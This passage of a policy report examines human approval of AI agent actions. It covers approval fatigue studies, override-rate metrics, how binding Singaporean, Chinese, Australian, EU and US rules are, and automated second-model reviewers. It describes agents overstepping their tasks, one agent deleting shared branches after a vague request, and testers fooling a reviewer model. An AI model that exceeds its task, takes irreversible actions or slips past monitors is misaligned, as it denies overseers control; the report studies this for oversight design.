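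A redesigned display helped another 12 people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Their higher confidence is still a reason not to judge an approval request by how much approvers like it. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which is another argument against relying on the agent's reasons.

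Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied how people dealt with manipulative web pages, both on their own and while supervising an agent. Hossain and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that supervision helped people avoid manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### Fewer requests

The usual reply to the objection is to ask for approval less often, which is the purpose of tiers. Yan tested two ways to do this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Members of the third group each wrote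 standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Who decided what needed approval | Participants | Requests per person | Overstepping actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since every action did | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Neither way of reducing requests improved protection. People with standing rules blocked the least overstepping, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Setting the rules also took time, so the rules did not reliably save time overall.

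The experiment is weaker evidence against tiers than it may seem. Eighteen requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue, since the sharp decline in Anthropic's study came after 50. Yan also assigned some of the third group without randomisation. One of the overstepping actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved, perhaps because they welcomed it. The experiment also didn't test tiers that an organisation sets for its staff, as Singapore's framework recommends. It still suggests that removing harmless requests will not by itself make people read the others more carefully.

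### Training

Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. They did not test a training course, but these results support IMDA's emphasis on expertise in the subject. A company that wants someone to approve payments should probably choose a bookkeeper over someone who is only experienced with AI agents.

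Feedback may help as well. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the rise. Any extra vigilance may also fade quickly. When a hidden defect came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24, but when a task without errors came in between, they caught one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that a yearly course would not be enough.

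### Two explanations for a low override rate

IMDA also recommends tracking how approvers behave. One indicator is the override rate, the share of an agent's actions that people reject or change. IMDA notes that a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but it may equally mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. The two invented offices below have the same override rate, assuming that neither clerk rejects a correct request.

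| Per 1,000 requests | Reliable agent, attentive clerk | Unreliable agent, inattentive clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests | 10 | 200 |
| Share the clerk notices | 60% | 3% |
| Requests the clerk rejects | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 4 | 194 |

A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent has improved or that the clerk has stopped reading. Asking whether the clerk trusts the agent may not show which is true. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so their repeated approvals may have reflected habit more than trust.

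A high rejection rate is ambiguous too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be right, but plans also leave more room for taste, and a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

IMDA's other indicator is response time, since very quick answers may signal fatigue. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time went to fixing the defect. But Hossain and colleagues found that participants decided faster and apparently better with the clearest request than with the log. A company should therefore compare response times only between requests of the same kind.

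IMDA also suggests comparing approvers with each other, which removes some of the ambiguity. If two clerks receive a random mix of the same agent's requests and one rejects 5% while the other rejects almost none, the agent's reliability cannot explain the difference. The comparison does not reveal the problem if both clerks have stopped paying attention.

A company could instead borrow the method of Anthropic's experiment and occasionally show its clerks a request it knows is wrong, with software that blocks the action if they approve it. This directly measures what share of errors the clerks catch, which makes the override rate easier to interpret. If clerks catch 60% of the planted errors and reject 0.6% of the real requests, then about 1% of the real requests are wrong, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

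## Which proposals are voluntary and which are binding

Most of the proposals are voluntary, including IMDA's framework in Singapore. A company there could ignore all of the framework's advice on monitoring approvers without breaking a rule. As of early November 2026, none of the proposals legally required a private company to have a person confirm an ordinary office agent's payments or emails.

A proposal's wording is a poor guide to whether it is binding. Engineers can write "MUST" in a specification that nobody has to adopt, and a vague policy statement may lead to a rule that takes products off the market. The table lists the proposals roughly from weakest to strongest legal force.

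| Document | Who should follow it | Typical wording | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 white paper | Developers, deployers and users | Suggestions and open questions | Nothing |
| A developer's rules for its own product | The developer's model and software | "Ask before", "refuse" | The developer may change its own rule |
| MCP specification | Developers connecting agents to tools | "SHOULD" and "MUST" | At most, the software does not conform |
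| Joint guidance of six agencies | Organisations that build or use agents | "Should", "strongly recommend" | No penalty |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations deploying agents in Singapore | "Should" | No penalty, but other laws still apply |
| TC260's July guidelines | Individuals and organisations in China | Practice guidance | No separate penalty, but other laws still apply |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Public authorities and firms | "Ensure", "clearly define" | No stated penalty, but binding measures may follow |
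| Australia's addendum | Government agencies | "Must" and "should" | The agency fails to meet the standard |
| A developer's terms of use | Its customers | Contractual duties | The customer may breach the contract or bear a loss |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | "Shall" | Fines, once the duties apply |

### Advice without a penalty

OpenAI's 2023 paper is not binding, even on OpenAI. The confirmation rules in its products have more practical effect, because users could not override Operator's refusal to trade stocks. But users cannot hold OpenAI to those rules, because the company can change its policy. A public promise may restrict the company a little. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US law against deceiving consumers, and it might take action against a developer that advertised confirmations and quietly dropped them.

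Proposals that use the word "must" can still be voluntary. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 guide for companies that security teams "must" verify on whose behalf an agent acts, but the document is only a practical guide for customers. The MCP specification also uses "MUST". An application that trusts labels from an unknown server violates the specification and may harm the user, but the MCP project cannot fine anyone. The China Software Industry Association's 2025 standard is also voluntary, as association standards in China generally are.

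The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe their joint text as practical guidance with recommendations. Biometric Update, a trade news site, quotes them as "strongly" recommending that organisations include agents' risks in their existing security model. One of the partners, the US agency CISA, can issue binding directives to civilian government agencies, but the joint guidance is not a binding directive.

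Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents there, including those that buy them from others. If a company's agent pays a fraudster because nobody checked the new bank details, nobody can punish the company for departing from the framework, but it still owes the supplier the money.

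China's July guidelines are not binding in themselves, although Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, files them under "cybersecurity regulation" and marks them as adopted. USITO reports that TC260 issued them as a practice guideline to support users of agents, in line with China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In the preface to a January draft from the same series, TC260's secretariat describes such guides as technical documents related to standards. A company therefore doesn't break the law merely by ignoring the July guidelines, but if its agent then leaks customers' data, it may well have broken one of the cybersecurity or data laws. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) describes TC260's later drafts on AI browsers and on interaction between agents as practice guidelines too, so finalising them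 would not by itself make them binding.

### What "must" means in the Australian addendum

The Digital Transformation Agency presents the whole addendum as "best practice guidance" that government bodies are "expected to apply", but some of its wording is stricter. Under criterion AGT.1.2, the agency writes that oversight "must be maintained" with a human in the loop or on the loop. It also writes that government bodies "must not progress" beyond early design or experimental stages until they have confirmed the quality, governance and security of their data.

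The structure of the parent standard explains much of this apparent contradiction. According to the law firm Dundas Lawyers, the standard has 42 statements and 148 criteria, and each criterion is either required or recommended. A government body has to satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard. If the addendum works the same way, "must" sets a condition for meeting the standard, much as it does in MCP's specification. On whether government bodies have to meet the standard at all, the addendum's introduction says only that they are "expected to apply" it.

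An agency that ignored AGT.1.2 would therefore fail the standard and might have to explain itself to a minister or an auditor. The Digital Transformation Agency calls itself the government's adviser on digital strategies, policies and standards, which doesn't suggest it can punish agencies. However, Dundas Lawyers note that the parent standard's required criteria are based on Australian legislation, regulation and policies, so an agency that ignored one could break an underlying law.

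The part of AGT.1.2 most relevant to approval, intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions, may not be mandatory even within the standard. It is only one item in a list below the criterion. The lists under the neighbouring criteria, on accountability and on explanations, begin with "This may include", which makes their items optional. The list under AGT.1.2 has no introduction, so its status is unclear. Dundas Lawyers describe the explanatory notes in the parent standard as non-mandatory. If the list is such a note, an agency could comply by having a clerk watch the agent, with no special process for irreversible actions.

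### China's Opinions as a source of later rules

China's Implementation Opinions contain few direct commands to companies, but they prepare for binding measures. Xinhua called them "implementation guidelines" in English. In Sinocism's translation, an official describes them as a concrete measure for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy. That connection gives ministries and local authorities a reason to act on them, even though point 6 has no penalty.

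In Geopolitechs' translation, point 11 of the Opinions provides for filings, tests and recalls in sensitive sectors, all of which must follow the law and security standards. A recall order would therefore need a legal basis outside the Opinions. Point 3 supports mandatory standards in sectors such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. Under China's standardisation law, a company may not sell a product that fails a mandatory standard.

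If a future standard for hospital agents required a doctor to confirm every change to a prescription, approval would become binding for one decision in point 6's middle class. Office agents would be unaffected, because point 11 treats office work as a lower-risk field. Point 3 does not name finance among its sectors, but Geopolitechs expects agents for financial risk control to face much stricter filing, testing and auditing than ordinary office agents.

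Under point 14, the three government bodies also want industry organisations to put pressure on companies by running voluntary credit evaluations and taking lawful disciplinary action over conduct such as false advertising or concealing defects. The pact that 20 organisations signed in November fits this approach. According to Lianhe Zaobao, its eight self-regulatory measures include monitoring and an automatic cut-off for abnormal behaviour. A signatory that let its agent make an important decision without the user would be breaking a public promise, which may damage its reputation but is not in itself illegal.

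### How voluntary advice can become binding

Voluntary advice can gain legal effect through contracts, government purchasing, financial supervision and the courts. In at least one documented case, a contract shifted responsibility for agents' mistakes. There are no known documented cases of the other three routes making an approval rule binding, though some may exist, because buyers and supervisors often keep such terms private.

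Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major AI provider, which it does not name, updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. The clause doesn't require approval, but it gives the customer a stronger financial reason to review the agent's actions. In the cost model, the customer bears the loss *L*. The provider, which may design the approval requests and so influence how many errors a clerk notices, has less to lose.

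A contract could also require approval directly. An insurer, for instance, might cover losses from an agent's payments only if a manager had approved each payment above $10,000. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, advises companies to cover security, logging, notice of incidents and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. It also recommends meaningful human oversight, but as a control the company applies itself rather than as a contract term.

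Governments can use purchasing contracts in the same way. Australia's AI technical standard covers procurement as well as design and use, according to the Australian Government Architecture website. A government body buying an agent could therefore make the addendum's oversight criterion a term of the contract. The contract would then require the supplier to provide that oversight, even though the addendum is for government bodies.

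A financial supervisor could ask a bank how it controls its agents and use published advice as a benchmark. The bank might then have to change its controls, even if the advice is voluntary for everyone else. In a nonbinding letter, US Senator Mark Warner has asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to develop rules for agents in financial services that protect consumers while still allowing innovation, Biometric Update reports.

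A court may use voluntary advice to decide whether a company took reasonable care. Guidance from six government agencies would be useful evidence of what a sensible company does, though rarely conclusive. A well-known American test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) resembles the cost model. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

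The attentive clerk's review of a $5,000 payment saves far more than it costs, so a company that skipped it would be in a weak position. A company whose clerks miss nearly every error could argue that review was not worth its cost, but a court might reply that the company should have given its clerks clearer requests.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act and older laws

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not list agent actions that need approval. The closest it comes is a rule that, with some exceptions, two competent people must confirm a remote biometric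 identification before anyone acts on it. An agent that screens job applicants would usually be high-risk, while one that only pays invoices normally would not. Under an amending law that took effect in July 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

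Some older EU laws affect particular actions more directly, although they were not written for agents. The second Payment Services Directive generally requires a bank to authenticate the person making an electronic payment and, for a remote payment, to link the authentication to a specific amount and payee. An agent could prepare the payment, but the user would often still have to confirm it. The exemptions include some small payments, trusted payees and secure corporate payment systems, so the rule might not apply to the office agent. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. A lender that uses an agent to decide on loans may therefore need to involve a person, though this rule also has exceptions.

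### Bills in the United States and plans in China

Several US bills would regulate agents, but their main provisions concern delegation, shutdown and liability. None is known to contain a general list of actions that a person must confirm. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Warner introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, comes closest. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it would let consumers authorize agents to use large online platforms for them if the agents' providers register with the FTC.

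Senator Mark Warner's June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The user would have to authorise the agent expressly, within a limited scope, and could revoke that permission. The agent would have to keep real-time records, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and not act against the user's directions or "reasonable expectations". Users could not waive these duties, so telling an agent to "buy whatever the office needs" would not excuse a purchase that no reasonable user would expect.

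The draft's list of duties requires an agent to get the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization" before it passes its authority to another company's agent, but not before each purchase or deletion. The rule on passing authority is close to an approval requirement for a single kind of action, although the user could presumably give permission in advance. The second agent would owe the user the same duties as the first, which would partly close the gap that appears when one agent hands a decisive step to another. The rule probably wouldn't cover transfers between two agents run by the same company.

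Under the June draft, the FTC could set more specific limits on an agent's access in particular commercial settings, taking account of privacy, financial security and personal safety. It might use that power to require confirmation of large purchases. When setting a fine, it would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a provider whose agents overstepped for 10,000 users could face a very large penalty.

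Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill leaves open who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, for example when a user asks it to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. A confirmation showing the price would prevent many such disputes. Fortune (2026) notes that the bill also would not expressly require verifiable evidence across all the systems involved, from the user's request to the final outcome. Signed mandates like those in Google's payment protocol could supply some of that evidence. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee.

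Two other bills focus on stopping agents that are already running. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Shutting down an agent would help against a long attack, but the office agent could send a $20,000 payment before anyone noticed a problem.

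Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement "reasonable safeguards". Courts would decide which safeguards are reasonable, and could consider the six agencies' advice on approving outbound network traffic as evidence. The bill would not cover an agent that simply paid the wrong supplier, because that is not hacking.

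Anthropic's draft bill, which the company confirmed on 16 October, covers much larger harms. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the federal government, with a judge's approval, block the release or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by then and was in recess until after the November elections. President Trump has also repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, as MeriTalk notes, so these bills seem unlikely to become law soon.

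China's State Council called for faster progress on AI laws in its 2026 legislative work plan, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The government's digital plan for 2026–2030 adds specific rules for agents and standards for identifying them, as reported in Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. The digital plan doesn't yet specify how an agent will show that it has authority to act for a user, so companies still cannot tell whether a general permission will be enough or some actions will need separate confirmation.

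## How far the proposals have been taken up

Little law requires the proposals, so their uptake depends on people choosing to follow them. Other documents may repeat the idea of an approval requirement, products may offer the control, and users may leave it switched on. The office agent's payments are protected only when users leave the control on, and this is the form of uptake with the least evidence.

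### Citations and feedback

Singapore's framework is the clearest case of borrowing from the proposals. IMDA cites the essay by Feng and colleagues as the source of its four degrees of human involvement. The framework's reading list also includes Meta's Rule of Two and Google's paper on secure agents. It omits OpenAI's 2023 white paper but includes an OpenAI guide to building agents. IMDA may therefore have picked up the white paper's argument indirectly or arrived at a similar rule independently.

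Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents, lists both the white paper and the essay among the works that helped frame it. This doesn't show that Anthropic endorses either work, and Anthropic ends the study by advising governments against requiring approval of every action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 products, grades each agent on the essay's scale. Kevin Feng helped write both the index and the essay, so this is better evidence that the scale is usable than that others have adopted it. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, by contrast, openly based a checklist on guidelines written by a different body, TC260.

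Similar wording without a citation is weak evidence that one organisation drew on another's proposal. Software had confirmation prompts for deletions long before AI agents existed, so two organisations could easily write "ask before deleting" independently.

More than 60 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, gave feedback that went into version 1.5 of Singapore's framework. Giving feedback doesn't commit a company to following the framework, and IMDA lists the main changes without saying who asked for them. Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Microsoft also wrote guidance that appears on the reading list. If the framework matches what these companies already recommend, that may be because they helped to shape it.

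### What Singapore's case studies can prove

Companies choose which case studies to submit to IMDA, and they describe their own systems. A company whose clerks had approved a fraudulent payment would have little reason to report it.

The case studies can still prove that a rule works in at least one real business. They can't show how common such rules are, or that a company adopted its rule because of the framework. The company may have designed its approvals earlier and matched them to IMDA's headings afterwards. The published figures also tend to measure savings. Dayos reports lower licence costs, and Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires, reports that a task that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes at a financial institution in Hong Kong. Neither figure measures how many mistakes a reviewer caught.

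Companies also mean different things by human approval:

- The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle an impact assessment, and those at the top an examination by its technology architects where appropriate. These reviews approve an agent before it starts work, not its individual actions.
- At PwC Singapore, agents draft parts of internal reports, and staff check and approve the text before anyone relies on it.
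- Ant International, a payments company, is trialling a tool that turns a user's goal into a step-by-step workflow. The user confirms the workflow once, and the tool converts it into code that can run repeatedly.

Ant's single confirmation is closer to a standing authorisation than to approval of each action, so counting all three companies as having adopted approval before consequential actions would overstate uptake.

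### Approval controls in 30 products

Staufer and colleagues provide a broader view because they, rather than the companies, chose the products. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 prominent, publicly available products that were useful for general tasks and could act with some independence. Twelve are chat applications, five are browser agents and 13 are platforms that businesses use to build their own agents.

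The researchers recorded 45 items of information about each agent as of 31 December 2025, including which actions need the user's approval and whether one approval covers later actions. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. A second person checked every entry. The companies then had four weeks to correct the entries for their own products, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

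| Finding | Number of agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer and command-line agents that need confirmation for sensitive operations, such as editing files or running commands | 3 |
| Browser agents that need confirmation only for high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying | 4 |
| Agents with a "watch mode" for overseeing critical actions live | 5 |
| Agents with a documented way to pause or stop them | 20 |
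| Agents that run autonomously with no documented way to stop them | 4 |

The first two rows describe how two types of agent usually work, and products other than the seven listed there also have approval controls. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a business build its own agents and requires approval by default. But a Breeze agent that starts automatically, say when a customer's record changes, can run in the background without approval.

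The count of four browser agents that ask before payments is also hard to interpret. Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet gave users no way to take part once a task had begun, so only three of the five browser agents could have asked. The four presumably include a product from another category, such as ChatGPT agent.

Coding agents seem to ask for approval when an action changes something, however small the change, while browser agents seem to ask when a mistake could have serious consequences. Developers have thus adopted selective approval, but not a common rule for when to require it.

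Business platforms leave much of the choice about human approval to the customer. Six of the 30 products let a business deploy agents that respond to events, such as a new email, with no human involvement while they run. If the office agent ran on one of these, whoever set it up would choose its approval rule.

The Index is a good guide to what companies disclose but a weaker one to what their products do. A company may offer a control that it hasn't documented, or document one that fails in practice. The Index also excludes agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and its cutoff came before the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 to how their coding agents handle approval.

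### What people leave switched on

A product can include an approval control that its users don't use. For example, Staufer and colleagues note that a Claude Code user can turn on automatic approval and let the agent take many steps alone.

Anthropic measured how often users do this, and what agents do more generally, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, each roughly one action, from agents its customers had built on its models. It also studied Claude Code sessions, which it can follow from start to finish.

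Anthropic used its model Claude, rather than a person, to classify which of the sampled actions were irreversible, based on each call, the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Staff could not inspect the sampled calls for privacy reasons, so they checked the method on internal data where possible. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so the category covers more than permanent deletion.

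At that rate, tiered approval looks practical, because an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 actions. However, a small share of actions can affect most tasks. If the office agent reads 124 documents and then pays one invoice, only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but the whole job leads up to that payment. The sample also gives extra weight to work with many steps, and nearly half of it was software engineering.

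Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a human involved "in some way". This is a much looser standard than approval, because someone can be involved in a conversation without confirming the action. Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The remaining 27% is more reliable, because Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved.

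Irreversible actions with no human involved matter most for the proposals, but the headline figures do not show how common they are. The sample contained about 8,000 irreversible actions. If 27% of these also had no human involved, that would be about 2,200 actions. The true number could be much lower if developers reserve human review for such steps, and some of the actions may have been tests with no real effect. However, human involvement was lower on complex work, at 67% of calls compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

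In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

That interpretation is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to approve actions automatically from the start. They may also attempt harder projects, which need more correction however they are supervised.

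The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons on its own, though some corrections may have prevented damage. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test and review it before release.

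Default settings also influence these figures. During the study Claude Code required approval by default, so users who never changed the settings counted as keeping approval on. Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default, so the share of sessions with manual approval has probably fallen. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief that cites the study, points out that it matters whether the developer, the deployer or the user chooses how often an agent pauses for approval.

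All these figures come from one company that sells agents, and its own model did much of the classifying. There is no known independent count of how often people keep approval switched on. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues. According to Anthropic, it found that agents in real use tend to be simple and supervised by people. That finding is broadly consistent with the 73% figure, but the survey does not measure approval either.

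OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside the company had permanently allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a command can run almost any program, so those users had given up most of the protection while formally keeping approval on.

### Approval by a second model

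Since April 2026, OpenAI's Codex has offered the option of having a second model review actions instead of asking the user to approve them. By the end of that month, most of the text that Codex's desktop version processed within OpenAI was processed with this option on. Whether such a review meets a requirement for human approval depends on how the requirement is worded.

| Document | Relevant wording | Would a second model's review be enough? |
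|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 white paper | The user authorises the action | No, unless the user's original request already authorised it |
| Joint guidance of the six agencies | Approval by "a human" for high stakes, by several agents for moderate stakes | Not for high stakes, and perhaps for moderate ones |
| Singapore's framework | Checkpoints that "require human approval" | Not at those checkpoints |
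| Australia's addendum | A human in the loop or on the loop | Possibly, if someone also watches and can intervene |
| China's Implementation Opinions | The user's authorisation | Unclear, because choosing this mode might count as authorising actions in advance |
| MCP specification | A human in the loop who can deny the use of a tool | Arguably, if the user can still stop the agent |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Human approval "or another reliable means of validation" | Yes, if the review is reliable enough |

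IMDA recommends using agents to monitor other agents, but as a complement to human oversight. An organisation can follow IMDA's framework and use the Codex feature, because it decides where its own checkpoints go. It could leave routine commands to the second model and have an engineer approve every release. The two conflict only if the model also handles approvals that the organisation, or the document it follows, has reserved for a person.

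Trębacz and colleagues write that when an agent interrupts constantly, some users switch to a mode in which the software enforces no limits, while others allow far too much in advance or approve commands they don't understand. The case for the change therefore rests on comparing it with these habits, not with careful human review. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, compared with three times with the second model.

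In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent had gone too far, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible, and 99.3% of attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The human testers in Anthropic's experiment did far worse, although the two companies used different cases. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Anthropic's own automated reviewer wrongly stopped only 0.4% of real traffic.

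But the results are weaker where approval matters most. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering to the attacks, the refusal rate fell from 99.3% to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed cases were not very serious. In their main test of usability, the second model approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, which shows that it will rarely get in users' way. But this agreement is not evidence of good judgement if those users were clicking without reading, as the researchers suspect some do.

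Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that testers misled the automated reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer offers no guarantee against a model that hides its intentions. An attacker who finds a request that fools the reviewer can try it on every company that uses the same system. Human reviewers make more mistakes, but the same request is less likely to fool all of them.

A second model also lacks information that only the user has. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's automated reviewer is designed to block that deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. Blocking is the right response, but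 the user still has to clarify which branches they meant.

A more accurate model cannot replace human approval when a company wants a named person to answer for a release, or when a user has kept a decision for themselves. These reasons matter little for routine commands, where the case for automated review is strong.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence on approval fatigue supports that, but it does not count against requiring approval for a few kinds of action. Anthropic also suggests that rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, without prescribing how. That standard is too weak for actions that finish before anyone can intervene.

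A company could have a person approve only the irreversible actions and the second model review the rest, instead of choosing between the 720 interruptions and the three. If Anthropic's 0.8% also held for Codex, which is uncertain, the person would see about 80 requests in 10,000. The company would still have to decide which actions count as irreversible and prevent its staff from switching off those requests.
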